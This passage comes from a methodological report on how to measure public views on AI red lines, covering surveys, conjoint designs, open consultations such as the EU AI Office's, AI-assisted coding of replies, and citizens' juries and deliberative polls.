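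### Who checks the briefing, and who answers

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. The Maryland team asked experts from each side of the debate to review the text for accuracy and balance, and changed the 2024 version in response to their comments. But the published documents do not include the reviewers' names or a list of the changes, so outsiders have to judge the balance from the questionnaire alone.

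The survey looks fair in some respects. Several of its arguments against regulation draw on organisations that hold those views, such as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes precautionary AI rules. But the case for testing mentioned people who lost wages and homes after software wrongly accused them of fraud, while the case against it was mostly about innovation and bureaucracy in general. The argument about higher prices gave no figures. The supposedly neutral description of testing also compared it to drug testing, which most people probably approve of. Whenever a proposal came with arguments, a supporting argument appeared first.

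A red lines survey could improve on this by having opponents of each ban write the case against it. Organisers should publish the reviewers' comments and vary which side's arguments come first. They should also ask a randomly chosen group the same questions without showing them any arguments. The Maryland survey had no such group, so nobody can tell whether its briefing changed support.

The response rate was 7.9%, so about 92% of the people invited did not complete the survey. This biases the result only if their views differ from those of respondents. Suppose 64% of nonrespondents favoured the weapons treaty, compared with 74% of respondents. Support among everyone invited would then be 0.079 × 74 + 0.921 × 64, or about 65%. It would fall below half only if fewer than 48% of nonrespondents were in favour. Weighting would remove only some of this bias.

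The finding that a majority supports the treaty is therefore fairly reliable, but small differences between proposals are not. The survey took about 20 minutes and included many arguments about AI to read, which may have put off people who find the subject dull. The calculation also covers only members of opt-in panels.

### A conjoint design for enforcing red lines

No study described here tested how people would trade one enforcement mechanism against another. A conjoint experiment could do so with five features:

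| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Who checks | Auditors hired by the company; a national regulator; an international inspectorate |
| How they check | Scheduled visits; surprise visits when someone suspects a breach; continuous monitoring |
| Penalty | A fine of 5% of yearly sales; loss of the licence to sell the system; prosecution of the managers responsible |
| Who must comply | Companies in the respondent's country; companies there and in allied countries; companies in every leading AI country, including the United States and China |
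| Delay to new AI products | None; six months; one year |

The ways of checking are adapted from *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which looks at what AI governance can learn from international security agreements. Judging which of them would catch a violation is a job for experts. The fine and the delays are placeholders.

Five features with three levels each make 243 packages. An international inspectorate makes little sense if only one country's companies must comply, so the software should drop the 27 packages with that combination. Analysts would then have to compare the three checkers using only packages whose other features allow all three.

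Nine pairs per person seems a sensible limit because Lundgren and Tallberg used nine, and some answers had already shifted by the later pairs. Three pairs could cover each of three red lines, which would ban unapproved self-copying, mass surveillance and advice on weapons of mass destruction. The order of the three should vary at random. This design would show whether people want, for example, surprise inspections for weapons advice but consider a regulator's scheduled visits enough for surveillance.

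As with a ranking, respondents also need a way to reject every option. After each pair, they should say whether they would want the package they chose to become law or would prefer no rule.

With 2,000 respondents, each level would appear about 4,000 times per red line. Judging by the precision of Lundgren and Tallberg's results for single countries, the difference between two levels would have a margin of error of roughly three points. The survey could therefore detect an effect as large as the preference for safety in most of their countries, but not one as small as the overall preference for international rules. Combining the three red lines would reduce the margin to a little under two points.

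Including the delay lets organisers estimate how much delay respondents would accept in return for other features. If replacing scheduled visits with surprise ones raised a package's chances of being chosen by six points, and a year's delay lowered them by six, respondents would on average accept about a year's delay in return for surprise visits. An ordinary poll can't produce such a figure. But the figure is an average, so it could hide a group that would accept no delay at all.

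Organisers who also want a ranking of the red lines should ask for it before presenting the pairs. *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, a registered experiment on AI traffic management, is testing whether making such choices changes how people prioritise efficiency, safety and privacy. If it does, a ranking taken afterwards would partly reflect the effect of making the choices.

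The design could also give a random half of the sample a briefing to read before the first pair, so that organisers could see whether its arguments make people more willing to accept a delay.

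## Running an open consultation

The surveys described so far test options the organisers have already written. An open consultation can reveal problems with those options. Because respondents choose whether to take part, it cannot show how many people support each option.

### From the call to the coded replies

Organisers begin by publishing a call for views, in which they explain what they will decide and when replies are due. A short deadline favours organisations with paid policy staff. In October 2025, Canada's innovation department gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. According to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, more than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time and a rewritten survey. Several signatories later organised a rival "People's Consultation on AI". Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*,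 notes that the government's expert task force also had an unrealistic deadline. The task force's reports came out in early February, but the public got no extension.

Many consultations mix closed and open questions. The European AI Office, which helps to implement the AI Act, paired them in its late 2024 consultation on the Act's prohibited practices. Respondents ticked the parts of a ban that needed clarification, then explained why. They also said whether they knew of an AI system that the ban might or might not cover and, if they did, described it. Staff can count the closed answers quickly, but they need the open answers to interpret them.

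Organisers then have to publicise the consultation, and the channels they use affect who replies. The AI Office invited businesses, trade unions and the general public, among others. *EC Consultation for Commission Guidelines on the application of the definition* (2024), a notice from the Central Bank of Ireland, passed on the invitation. A central bank's website reaches compliance officers, but few warehouse workers whose employers use software to monitor their mood. To hear from those workers, organisers would probably have to go through unions and offer a short form without legal terms.

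Once the replies are in, staff remove accidental duplicates and group letters copied from the same template. They read a sample to draw up a list of themes, such as "the ban would cover harmless software" or "the exception for police is too wide". Two readers then assign themes to each reply independently and compare their results. One measure of their agreement is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × themes both readers chose / (themes reader 1 chose + themes reader 2 chose)

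If one reader chooses A and B and the other chooses A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2/(2 + 3), or 0.8. A score of 1 means they agree completely.

Even trained readers often disagree about which themes a reply contains. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), from a British government unit, describes a test in which pairs of reviewers checked 17,000 replies to a consultation on disability benefits. They chose identical themes for 65% of the replies, with an average F1 score of 0.71. Both reviewers had started from the same themes suggested by software, so they would probably have agreed less without those suggestions. When readers often disagree about a theme, the organisers should define it more clearly and code the replies again.

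### Why submissions are not votes

Suppose a town of 100,000 people considers banning facial recognition in its streets, and 20,000 residents want the ban while 80,000 oppose it. The supporters are organised and 2% of them write in, but only 0.1% of the opponents do. The town receives 400 submissions for the ban and 80 against, so 83% of submissions favour the ban although 80% of residents oppose it.

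*Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* (2026), by France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, reports on an online consultation that drew 6,122 respondents between 10 December 2025 and 12 January 2026. Managers and senior professionals made up 45% of them, manual workers 0.4% and agricultural workers 0.25%. The council warns of this skew in its results, which it calls "community bias". It says future consultations cannot take place only online, because digital exclusion affects 31.5% of the French population.

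Weighting couldn't fix such a sample, because 0.4% of 6,122 is only about 24 manual workers. If manual workers made up 10% of the population, each of the 24 would have to count 25 times, and the result for all manual workers would depend on these few unusually motivated people.

The council found that 58% of respondents favoured strict oversight of personal AI use. This doesn't show that most French people do. It is also weak evidence of views on red lines, because the council reports the figure among its findings on the environment, and respondents may have been thinking about electricity use rather than dangerous behaviour.

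The arguments in a consultation are just as useful when the respondents are unrepresentative. If one respondent notices that a ban on self-copying AI would outlaw routine backups, the organisers need to fix the wording.

### What the European AI Office learned from 383 replies

The AI Office ran its consultation from 13 November to 11 December 2024. In its call, which the industry alliance AIOTI (2024) reproduces in its submission, the Office asked for concrete examples of AI systems and for problems in applying the AI Act. It did not ask which practices to ban, because the Act was already law. The European Commission then drew on the replies to write guidelines.

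The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies for the Commission. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) covers all 88 questions, 21 of them about the respondents. The counts of yes, no and missing answers add up to 383 replies.

Industry bodies sent 20.9% of the replies, providers of AI systems 15.1%, and deployers, the organisations that use such systems, 11.2%. Together, these three industry groups sent 47.2%. Civil society organisations sent 14.1%, academics 10.7% and public authorities 8.1%. Ordinary citizens sent 5.74%, or about 22 replies. CEPS warns that the consultation may not fully represent the people whom AI systems affect most. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, wrongly describes industry's 47.2% as a majority in *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions*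 (2025).

For each prohibition, the table shows how many respondents wanted clarification of the element queried most often, how many chose "none of the above", and how many knew of a borderline system. The rows follow the order of the questionnaire.

| Prohibition | Wanted clarification | None of the above | Knew of a borderline system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deception | 204 | 28 | about 92 |
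| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 176 | 37 | about 74 |
| Social scoring | 168 | 46 | 85 |
| Predicting crime by individuals | 119 | 56 | 47 |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | 126 | 53 | 42 |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | 155 | 45 | 94 |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | 109 | 61 | 40 |
| Real-time biometric identification by police | 99 | 58 | no comparable figure |

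The ban on manipulation drew the most requests, but it also came first in a long questionnaire, and the last ban drew the fewest. Respondents were probably tiring, or skipping bans that did not concern them. When the Office asked for examples of systems that clearly broke a ban, 39% of respondents left the question blank for manipulation and 56% for biometric identification.

Emotion recognition breaks the pattern because it came sixth yet drew more requests than the two bans before it. It also drew the most borderline systems of any ban. This is the table's best evidence that a particular ban is unclear. By contrast, CEPS's executive summary says respondents were particularly concerned about biometric categorisation, which ranked seventh of eight by number of requests. Respondents may have expressed more concern in their written comments than the counts suggest, but CEPS does not say how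 many people made those comments.

CEPS also does not break the requests down by type of respondent, although companies that wanted narrower bans and campaigners that wanted wider ones may both have asked for clarification. Banks and payment companies wanted the guidelines to say that fraud detection does not count as predicting crime. *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines on the Application of the Definition* (2024), by the marketing federation FEDMA, distinguishes traditional software with fixed rules from AI that learns, which would help to keep such software outside the Act. CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, wanted the bans to cover private companies explicitly and to treat "dark patterns" (designs that trick users) as manipulation.

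Outsiders can try to fill this gap. Lanamäki (2025), in *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*, used EU access-to-documents rules to obtain the submissions from industry bodies and academics. Even if every reply were sorted by type, the counts would need careful interpretation, because 18% of respondents answered on behalf of other organisations, and a federation with hundreds of members counts as one reply, just as a citizen does.

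The written answers were more useful than the counts, because respondents found cases that the law's authors may not have considered:

- A system that detects tiredness in drivers might be recognising an emotion or just a physical state.
- Some customer-service chatbots adapt their replies to the user's apparent mood, although nobody uses them to monitor staff.
- Hospitals use software to predict which psychiatric patients may become aggressive, which resembles predicting crime.
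- A tool that collects faces only from one refugee camp might count as targeted or untargeted.

Respondents also pointed out that police might get around the ban on real-time identification by adding a short delay. They asked the Commission to set a minimum time before identification no longer counts as "real-time". For other bans, they named systems that they believed were already in violation, such as the facial recognition databases of Clearview AI and PimEyes.

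Organisers could use the same kind of question for red lines on AI behaviour. For example, before proposing a ban on self-copying AI, they could ask software companies to describe any product they sell that copies itself and say whether the draft ban would forbid it.

### Voting on proposals on Make.org

The public consultation for the Paris AI summit, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), let people vote on one another's ideas. It ran on the platform Make.org from 18 September to 4 November 2024. Its 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes, about ten each, on 649 proposals.

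Participants could agree or disagree with a proposal and also label it "Favourite", "Realistic", "Obvious" or "Nonsense!". Make.org's algorithm uses the votes and labels to identify the best proposals, which the platform groups into "popular ideas". The results page does not show how much each label counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether another formula would have promoted different proposals.

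The leading ideas were to monitor the expansion of AI and define its role in society (86% agreed), harmonise ethics and global governance (85%), use AI to safeguard democracies (84%) and strengthen legal frameworks (81%). Strengthening legal frameworks had the lowest "Realistic" score of the four, at 22%. This may mean people want tighter rules but doubt they will get them, though many voters may not have used the labels.

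Calls to give up AI altogether divided participants. They voted 44% to 38% in favour of the proposal that AI "should be banned outright", and 49% to 39% in favour of a proposal to stop using AI because of its "perverse uses". Make.org lists both as "controversial". If the outright ban received an average number of votes, about 187, its six-point lead could easily be due to chance, even in a random sample.

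These votes don't show what participants thought about red lines. A ban on all AI is far broader than any limit campaigners have proposed, and the results page has no vote on a specific limit, such as a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. The method also favours vague proposals, such as harmonising ethics, because few people will vote against them. An organiser who wants votes on red lines could post ten specific bans at the start and let participants add more.

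The voters were not representative of the population either. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 35 to 44 cast only 8%, about half their share of the population. The Canadian consultation instead underrepresented older people. Only 5% of the respondents who gave their age were 65 or over, whereas that age group cast 29% of the votes on Make.org.

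### Campaign letters and machine-written replies

Campaign groups often give their supporters a letter to sign and send. Most senders presumably agree with it, so organisers shouldn't discard these replies. But counting every copy as a separate reply distorts the results. Suppose 400 people write their own replies about red lines, of whom 120 mention biological weapons and 40 mention self-copying AI. A campaign then delivers 300 copies of one letter about self-copying. Self-copying rises from 10% of replies to 49%, and biological weapons fall from 30% to 17%, although the copies add at most a few new arguments.

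When many people send the same letter, it is better to code it once and report the number of senders separately. Software can find the copies by matching text, even if some senders changed a few words. Staff should also read any sentences that senders added, because these may describe something that happened to them.

Text matching fails if somebody asks a language model to make the same point in 300 different ways and submits the results under 300 names. Organisers can require a confirmed email address or contact a random sample of respondents to check that they exist. But these checks may deter real people, such as employees who want to report what their company's software does. The EU form asked for names and email addresses but let individuals stay anonymous in the published version, which seems a reasonable compromise. Organisers shouldn't treat every machine-written sentence as fraud,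 since some people use a chatbot to express their own views in a foreign language.

Machine-written replies do the most damage when organisers count submissions. A reply that points out a real loophole, such as the one in the ban on real-time identification, is useful even if a chatbot wrote it. Invented evidence is a bigger danger, so staff should check that any system or incident cited in a reply is real before they rely on it to redraft a ban.

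### What language models miss in the replies

Governments also increasingly use language models to read the replies, because they receive so many. Carvao (2025) reports that the US government received more than 10,000 responses when it asked for views on its AI Action Plan. British ministries run about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses.

The British reviewers who checked the replies on disability benefits were testing Consult, a tool that the Incubator for AI built. It drafts a list of themes, which officials edit, and a language model then assigns the themes to each reply. Single reviewers left the tool's choices unchanged for 73% of 70,738 replies, and the average F1 score was 0.816, compared with 0.71 between two humans. But the reviewers were correcting the tool's choices rather than making their own, and they spent a median of 19 seconds on each reply. People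 tend to accept plausible suggestions, so the score would probably have been lower if reviewers had not seen the tool's answers.

Results on other subjects were similar. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.76 for a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a call for views about water, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. All these figures come from the government that developed the tool.

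Consult seems good at finding the most common themes. In the consultation on disability benefits, reviewers' corrections moved themes by an average of only half a place in the ranking. But the Incubator for AI left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies, and in a consultation on red lines those may be the most valuable. A loophole that three respondents noticed matters more than a hundred replies saying safety is important. Reviewers also added almost three times as many themes as they removed, which suggests that the tool misses themes more often than it wrongly adds them.

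*Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), from Canada's innovation department (ISED), summarises about 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 respondents to a consultation. Four language models helped to sort the answers, and human reviewers checked the results. The department says this was months faster than traditional methods.

The summary has little information about how common each view was. For example, it mentions calls for independent audits, certification and penalties, but not how many people made them. The technology news site BetaKit tried to fill this gap by counting keywords in the published data. Its *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The measure is crude because the word "privacy" counted as a sign of concern even if the respondent was praising Canada's privacy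 laws.

The summary also left out disagreements. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compares it with the 32 reports by the government's expert task force, which the department had analysed in the same way. Some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms, but the summary presents trust as a settled goal. Geist used chatbots for the comparison, so it may contain errors too, but readers can check it against the reports, which the government published. The language models may not have caused the omissions, since officials reviewed the text and civil servants can write bland summaries without them.

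### Reporting who made each argument

Organisers can prevent some of these misunderstandings by reporting results by type of respondent. Suppose 60% of the roughly 181 industry respondents in the EU consultation wanted an exemption for fraud detection, but only 10% of the 54 civil society organisations did. The combined figure would be just under half, which would make the public look evenly divided. It would hide the disagreement between the two groups and give industry more than three times the weight of civil society, because industry sent more replies.

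The organisers should also publish the submissions, apart from personal details, along with the list of themes and any instructions they gave to a language model. Outsiders can then count the themes again or look for arguments that the summary left out. To catch rare arguments, two people could read a random sample of submissions in full and note every point the software missed. If they keep finding new points, the software's list isn't complete enough to use for redrafting a ban.

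A table of distinct arguments would be more useful than percentages. Each row would give one argument, the types of respondent who made it, any evidence they offered, and how the organisers responded. For the ban on real-time identification, a row might record that two civil society groups and one academic said police could get around the ban by adding a short delay, and that the organisers accepted this and set a minimum delay in the new draft.

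## Holding a citizens' jury or assembly

Members of a citizens' jury or assembly have to defend their views to people who disagree, which respondents to an open consultation rarely have to do. They meet for anything from a day to several weekends. A jury usually has about 8 to 25 members, and an assembly 40 or more.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, cite an OECD database of 733 such exercises up to 2023, but found only a few about AI. They say the method suits choices that have no clearly right answer, involve trade-offs between values and need more than a technical solution. The choice of whether to ban AI mass surveillance meets these conditions.

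### The remit and the lottery

Organisers begin with the remit, the question the group must answer. The UK People's Panel on AI, which met in 2023 around the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, considered what society should be protected from. An open question like this lets members raise dangers the organisers missed, but it encourages broad aims rather than rules. Organisers who want red lines should ask about prohibitions, with a question such as "Which of these ten acts should the law forbid first, who would have to obey, and how would anyone catch a breach?" They should also let members add a ban, reject one or conclude that none is needed.

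The next step is sortition, the selection of members by lot. In November 2025, the Swiss technology institute EPFL and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 completed a questionnaire. The organisers selected 40 members from the 177 respondents who were willing to attend for four days.

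A simple lottery among the 177 could easily have produced an unrepresentative group. A minority that makes up 5% of the population has about a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of being missing from a purely random jury of 24. The chance is about 13% for an assembly of 40 and 66% for a jury of eight. The Swiss organisers therefore set targets for traits such as age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet them, giving better odds to the kinds of people who were scarce among the volunteers.

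The targets also offset some of the differences between people who volunteer and people who don't:

| Group | University-level education | 8–10 on a left–right scale of 0–10 | Living in the canton of Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 734 survey respondents | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| 177 volunteers | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
| 40 members | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

Selection balances an assembly only on the traits that organisers choose. The questionnaire asked how people felt about AI (37% were positive and 31% negative), but the published selection criteria do not include these attitudes. If enthusiasts were more willing to give up two weekends, the assembly may have leaned towards them. Organisers of a panel on red lines should balance it on attitudes to AI, since these probably affect people's support for a ban more than their canton does.

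A lottery does less to make a jury representative when it draws only from volunteers. The Brussels jury that Pop Stefanija and Heyman studied drew 20 people from 100 who had responded to online and street campaigns. Several told the researchers that they were already interested in AI or civic projects.

The National Youth Council of Ireland also started with volunteers when it recruited six juries of eight young people (Murray, 2026, *Irish Young People Decode AI*). It advertised on social media and emailed youth groups and schools in disadvantaged areas, then used software to select 48 applicants who fitted its quotas. One quota reserved 12 places for ethnic minorities as a whole. The final group included 16 people from ethnic minorities, but no Travellers or Roma. If a ban particularly concerns one small group, that group needs its own quota.

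### From the briefing to the final vote

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends, two weeks apart:

1. **Day 1.** Members agreed on rules for their discussions. They heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and met two members of the Swiss parliament.
2. **Day 2.** They questioned experts, worked in small groups to identify the main issues and voted on which they preferred. Eight clusters of issues remained.
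3. **Day 3.** The groups argued over which issues mattered most, merged some and kept five. Five working groups then wrote objectives, one group for each issue.
4. **Day 4.** The groups drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated them and voted where necessary, keeping two for society and two for policymakers on each issue.

Members watched the final edits on a large screen, and the organisers published the French text without changing it. This protects against distortion in summaries, such as when a "general ban" became "the consideration of a ban" in the Future of Life Institute's consultation. In Ireland, the youth council's staff compiled the recommendations and guarded against the same risk by inviting two members of each jury to check the draft against the original notes.

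The Swiss report does not include vote counts, so readers cannot tell whether a proposal passed by 38 votes to 2 or by 21 to 19. If a jury on AI red lines held a secret ballot on each ban and published the count with the minority's reasons, readers would see which limits nearly everyone accepted.

Organisers also have to keep people coming. Of the 20 people selected in Brussels, 14 attended the first session, 12 the second and nine the third, even though the sessions were at weekends and the organisers paid participants. At this rate of loss, organisers would need to select about 45 people to finish with 20. They would also need to check the balance again at the end, because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. The Irish organisers chose 24 alternates in advance.

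### Did the panels produce bans?

| Panel | Members and length | Specific bans | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people, about a week | None | Calls for new governing arrangements |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people, four days | None | New public bodies, funding and labels |
| Irish youth juries | 48 people in six juries, one day each | Several | Detailed rules for companies and government |
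| Brussels jury | 20 selected, nine at the end, three days | One conditional ban | Seven general principles |

The UK panel wanted a global body to govern AI and a bigger role for citizens in governing it at home. That body would still have to decide what to forbid.

The Swiss assembly's 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical standards and a task force on cybercrime. Members also wanted a label for human-made works and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The proposal closest to a prohibition would give authors the right to refuse to let AI use their work.

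They were concerned about dangerous AI. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In the preamble to their proposals, members call for limits on the "autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems". But this call did not become one of the 20 proposals, and nobody specified which decisions an AI system must not make. Because the assembly chose its own issues, it did not have to draft any limits during its four days on AI.

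The Irish juries each had a narrower subject, and they were more specific. Their 61 recommendations include these prohibitions:

- Chatbots should not give advice on mental or physical health, but refer users to support services.
- Ireland's youth mental health system should not use AI chatbots.
- Free AI tools should not train on what under-18s type into them.
- Companies should not ask for passports or biometric data to verify users' ages.

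The ban on health advice is a behaviour red line, and a regulator could test compliance by asking chatbots about symptoms, but someone would first have to decide whether "drink more water in hot weather" counts as health advice. Another recommendation, from the jury on misinformation, is closer to being enforceable. The jury asked the Irish government to bring Section 30 of the Data Protection Act into force, with amendments if necessary. Section 30 would make it an offence to process children's data for marketing or micro-targeting, but the government has never brought it into force because of doubts about its compatibility with EU law.

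The young people's juries on chatbots and on AI law both opposed a ban on AI for young people. They preferred better regulation, with different rules for children under 12. This is evidence that panels don't approve every restriction they discuss.

Jurors in Brussels considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households kept their electricity during a shortage. Most of their seven principles resemble those in existing ethics guidelines, such as respecting privacy and avoiding biased data. One is closer to a red line because it forbids the system from cutting anyone off "without validation of the situation". To enforce it, a regulator would need to know who has to validate the situation, how quickly, and what happens if nobody can.

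### Deliberative polls

A jury has to agree on a text. In a deliberative poll, participants instead answer a questionnaire privately, before and after reading a briefing, talking in small groups and questioning experts. The group is also larger, usually a few hundred people, so organisers can measure how opinion changed.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as bookings and payments for a user. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part online. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on the project. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. After discussion, they were open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing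 an action.

They therefore preferred a conditional limit to an outright ban. A law based on their views might bar agents from making payments without the user's approval. Part of this preference probably existed before the deliberation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a separate survey of more than a thousand people, informed the forum. About eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower.

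Stanford's account and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describe the findings without before-and-after percentages, so readers can't tell from them whether openness to riskier uses rose by three points or by thirty.

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated about AI agents in October 2024. The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies' *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% before the forum to 84% after it. Support fell for the claim that proactive agents are intrusive and rose for the claim that agents save companies time and resources.

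The Turkish figure does not show that deliberation led people to use AI. Participants may have tried a chatbot out of curiosity after the first questionnaire, or learned during the briefing that an app they already used counted as AI. Stanford also gave both questionnaires to a control group of 1,033 people who did not deliberate, to separate such effects from those of outside events.

Suppose support for a ban on unapproved payments rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% among controls. News coverage or answering the same question twice may explain five points of the participants' rise, which leaves seven for the deliberation. But the groups must be large enough to detect that difference. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 American participants and 273 controls for an October 2025 national poll about Colorado's AI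 law. If both groups were random samples and about evenly split on the question, the difference between their final percentages would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The margin would be about 18 points for the separate Colorado sample, which had 52 participants and 67 controls. Comparing each person's first and final answers can narrow these margins, but a seven-point effect in Colorado would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

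### Can lay people judge technical questions?

Participants seem to learn, and learning can change their views. The Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law's *Science and Technology* describes a deliberative poll on AI in the public sector that had a control group. Participants became more supportive of specific uses as they learned more about them. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, although that assembly had no control group. Campaigners therefore can't assume that people who know more about AI will want more bans. But these results don't show that informed people oppose red lines, since someone can welcome AI in hospitals and still want to forbid AI from copying itself.

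Jurors can learn only so much in a short time. The Irish juries had half an hour with their expert witness, including questions. One jury recommended adopting the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which, as Murray notes, the EU withdrew in October 2025. A lawyer who stayed for the afternoon could have helped the jury recommend a new liability law instead.

The jury on chatbots handled a technical problem better. Its members felt AI "companions", which users treat as friends or partners, need stricter safeguards than ordinary chatbots, but they struggled to explain the difference, so they asked the government to write the definitions. Leaving definitions to specialists would also suit red lines, preferably with the definitions ready before the jury's final session so that members can check whether they cover what the jury meant.

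In Brussels, jurors repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would decide. Nobody could tell them, because the system did not exist. Pop Stefanija and Heyman say this is partly why the results were abstract. A jury on self-improving AI would face the same difficulty, since even specialists disagree about what such systems will be able to do. Organisers could give jurors two or three specific scenarios and ask which the law should forbid.

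### Steering through framing and witnesses

The organisers of the Brussels jury steered its discussion. They were working on a research project about using AI to distribute electricity, so they told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this at all. One juror complained that the process had "a lot of bias", mainly because there was no debate about whether AI was necessary or desirable. A jury run this way cannot easily propose a red line against a technology, though it can propose conditions for using it.

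Steering is harder to establish in the other cases. The EPFL AI Center organised and hosted the Swiss assembly and supplied its main expert. The assembly then recommended long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL among its examples. Members may have got this idea from their hosts. But before the assembly met, 57% of survey respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so the assembly might have recommended the funding anyway. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. This shows that they felt fairly treated, but they could not easily judge how hearing from other experts would have changed their views.

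In Ireland, an executive at Microsoft wrote the briefing papers for five of the six juries of young people. Even so, the jury on AI law said technology companies should not lead debates about regulation and wanted them to be liable for what their systems produce. The juries on AI law and chatbots received the same briefing paper, and both opposed a ban for young people. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of what young people think if they had read papers by different people.

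Companies can also steer a deliberation by choosing its question. According to Meta, the guiding questions of the forum on AI agents were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Stanford had outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, check the briefing materials for balance, but that check doesn't change the question from the value of agents to what agents must never do. Malkin and Alnemr examine the purpose and remit of several deliberations that technology companies commissioned, according to a summary of their paper in The Living Library. The purpose and remit of any panel on red lines should be examined too.

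Organisers can test whether the choice of witnesses sways a jury by running two juries at once, with the same remit but witnesses chosen by opposing sides. If both juries rank the same ban first, the choice of witnesses probably did not determine the result. Organisers can also reserve part of the budget for witnesses whom the jurors request after the first day.

### Group drift and rankings by 40 people

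Groups of like-minded people often become more extreme as they talk, because they mostly hear arguments for what they already believe. Choosing participants by lot (sortition) reduces this risk by mixing people who disagree. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, the views of people who had used AI and those who hadn't generally moved closer together. Non-users were much less willing to accept offensive chatbots, for example, but such gaps narrowed after discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studied three online deliberative polls and links changes of opinion to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, which is what organisers hope for.

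Agreement can also result from social pressure or fatigue. Pop Stefanija and Heyman criticise their own jury for aiming at consensus, because disagreements can reveal problems that a shared text leaves out. If three of 24 jurors think a ban on self-copying would outlaw backups, the report should record their objection even if they gave in by the final afternoon. Private votes before and after the discussion would show how many people changed their minds.

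Small panels are much worse at ranking. Suppose 24 of 40 members consider a ban on weapons advice more urgent than a ban on self-copying. If the population were evenly divided, a random group of 40 would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 27% of the time. Members also influence one another over four days together, so their votes provide less independent information than 40 separate interviews would.

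Several juries can support a ranking better than one. If three juries each picked a favourite from eight bans at random, all three would agree only once in 64 times. Agreement would therefore be informative, provided the juries had not all read the same briefing. A cheaper approach is to have one jury improve the wording and work out the best arguments on each side, and to poll at least a thousand people for the ranking.

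Such contests can be close, as the choice of topics for the Irish juries shows. Applicants each picked four of 11 suggested topics, and the organisers used the six with the most votes. Chatbots took the last of the six places with 47 votes, against 45 for social media algorithms. If two applicants had picked algorithms instead of chatbots, the jury that proposed the ban on health advice would probably never have met.

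Even a perfectly chosen assembly leaves out almost everyone. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests using media coverage to spread the participants' reasons as well as their conclusions. People who did not take part can then judge those reasons for themselves.

### Time, money and a global citizens' track

The Swiss assembly took 160 participant-days. At a placeholder rate of $150 a day, paying members would cost $24,000. Organisers also have to pay for invitations, facilitators, rooms, meals and travel, which together probably cost more than the payments to members. The published reports on the Swiss and Brussels panels do not include a budget. The Swiss report appeared about three months after the final session, so a government that needs advice within weeks would have to plan a panel well before it knows the exact question.

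An online process can be much cheaper. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) estimated that its process could run in two weeks with more than 1,500 participants for about $10,000. Participants answered questions and voted on one another's statements, but did not spend days talking face to face.

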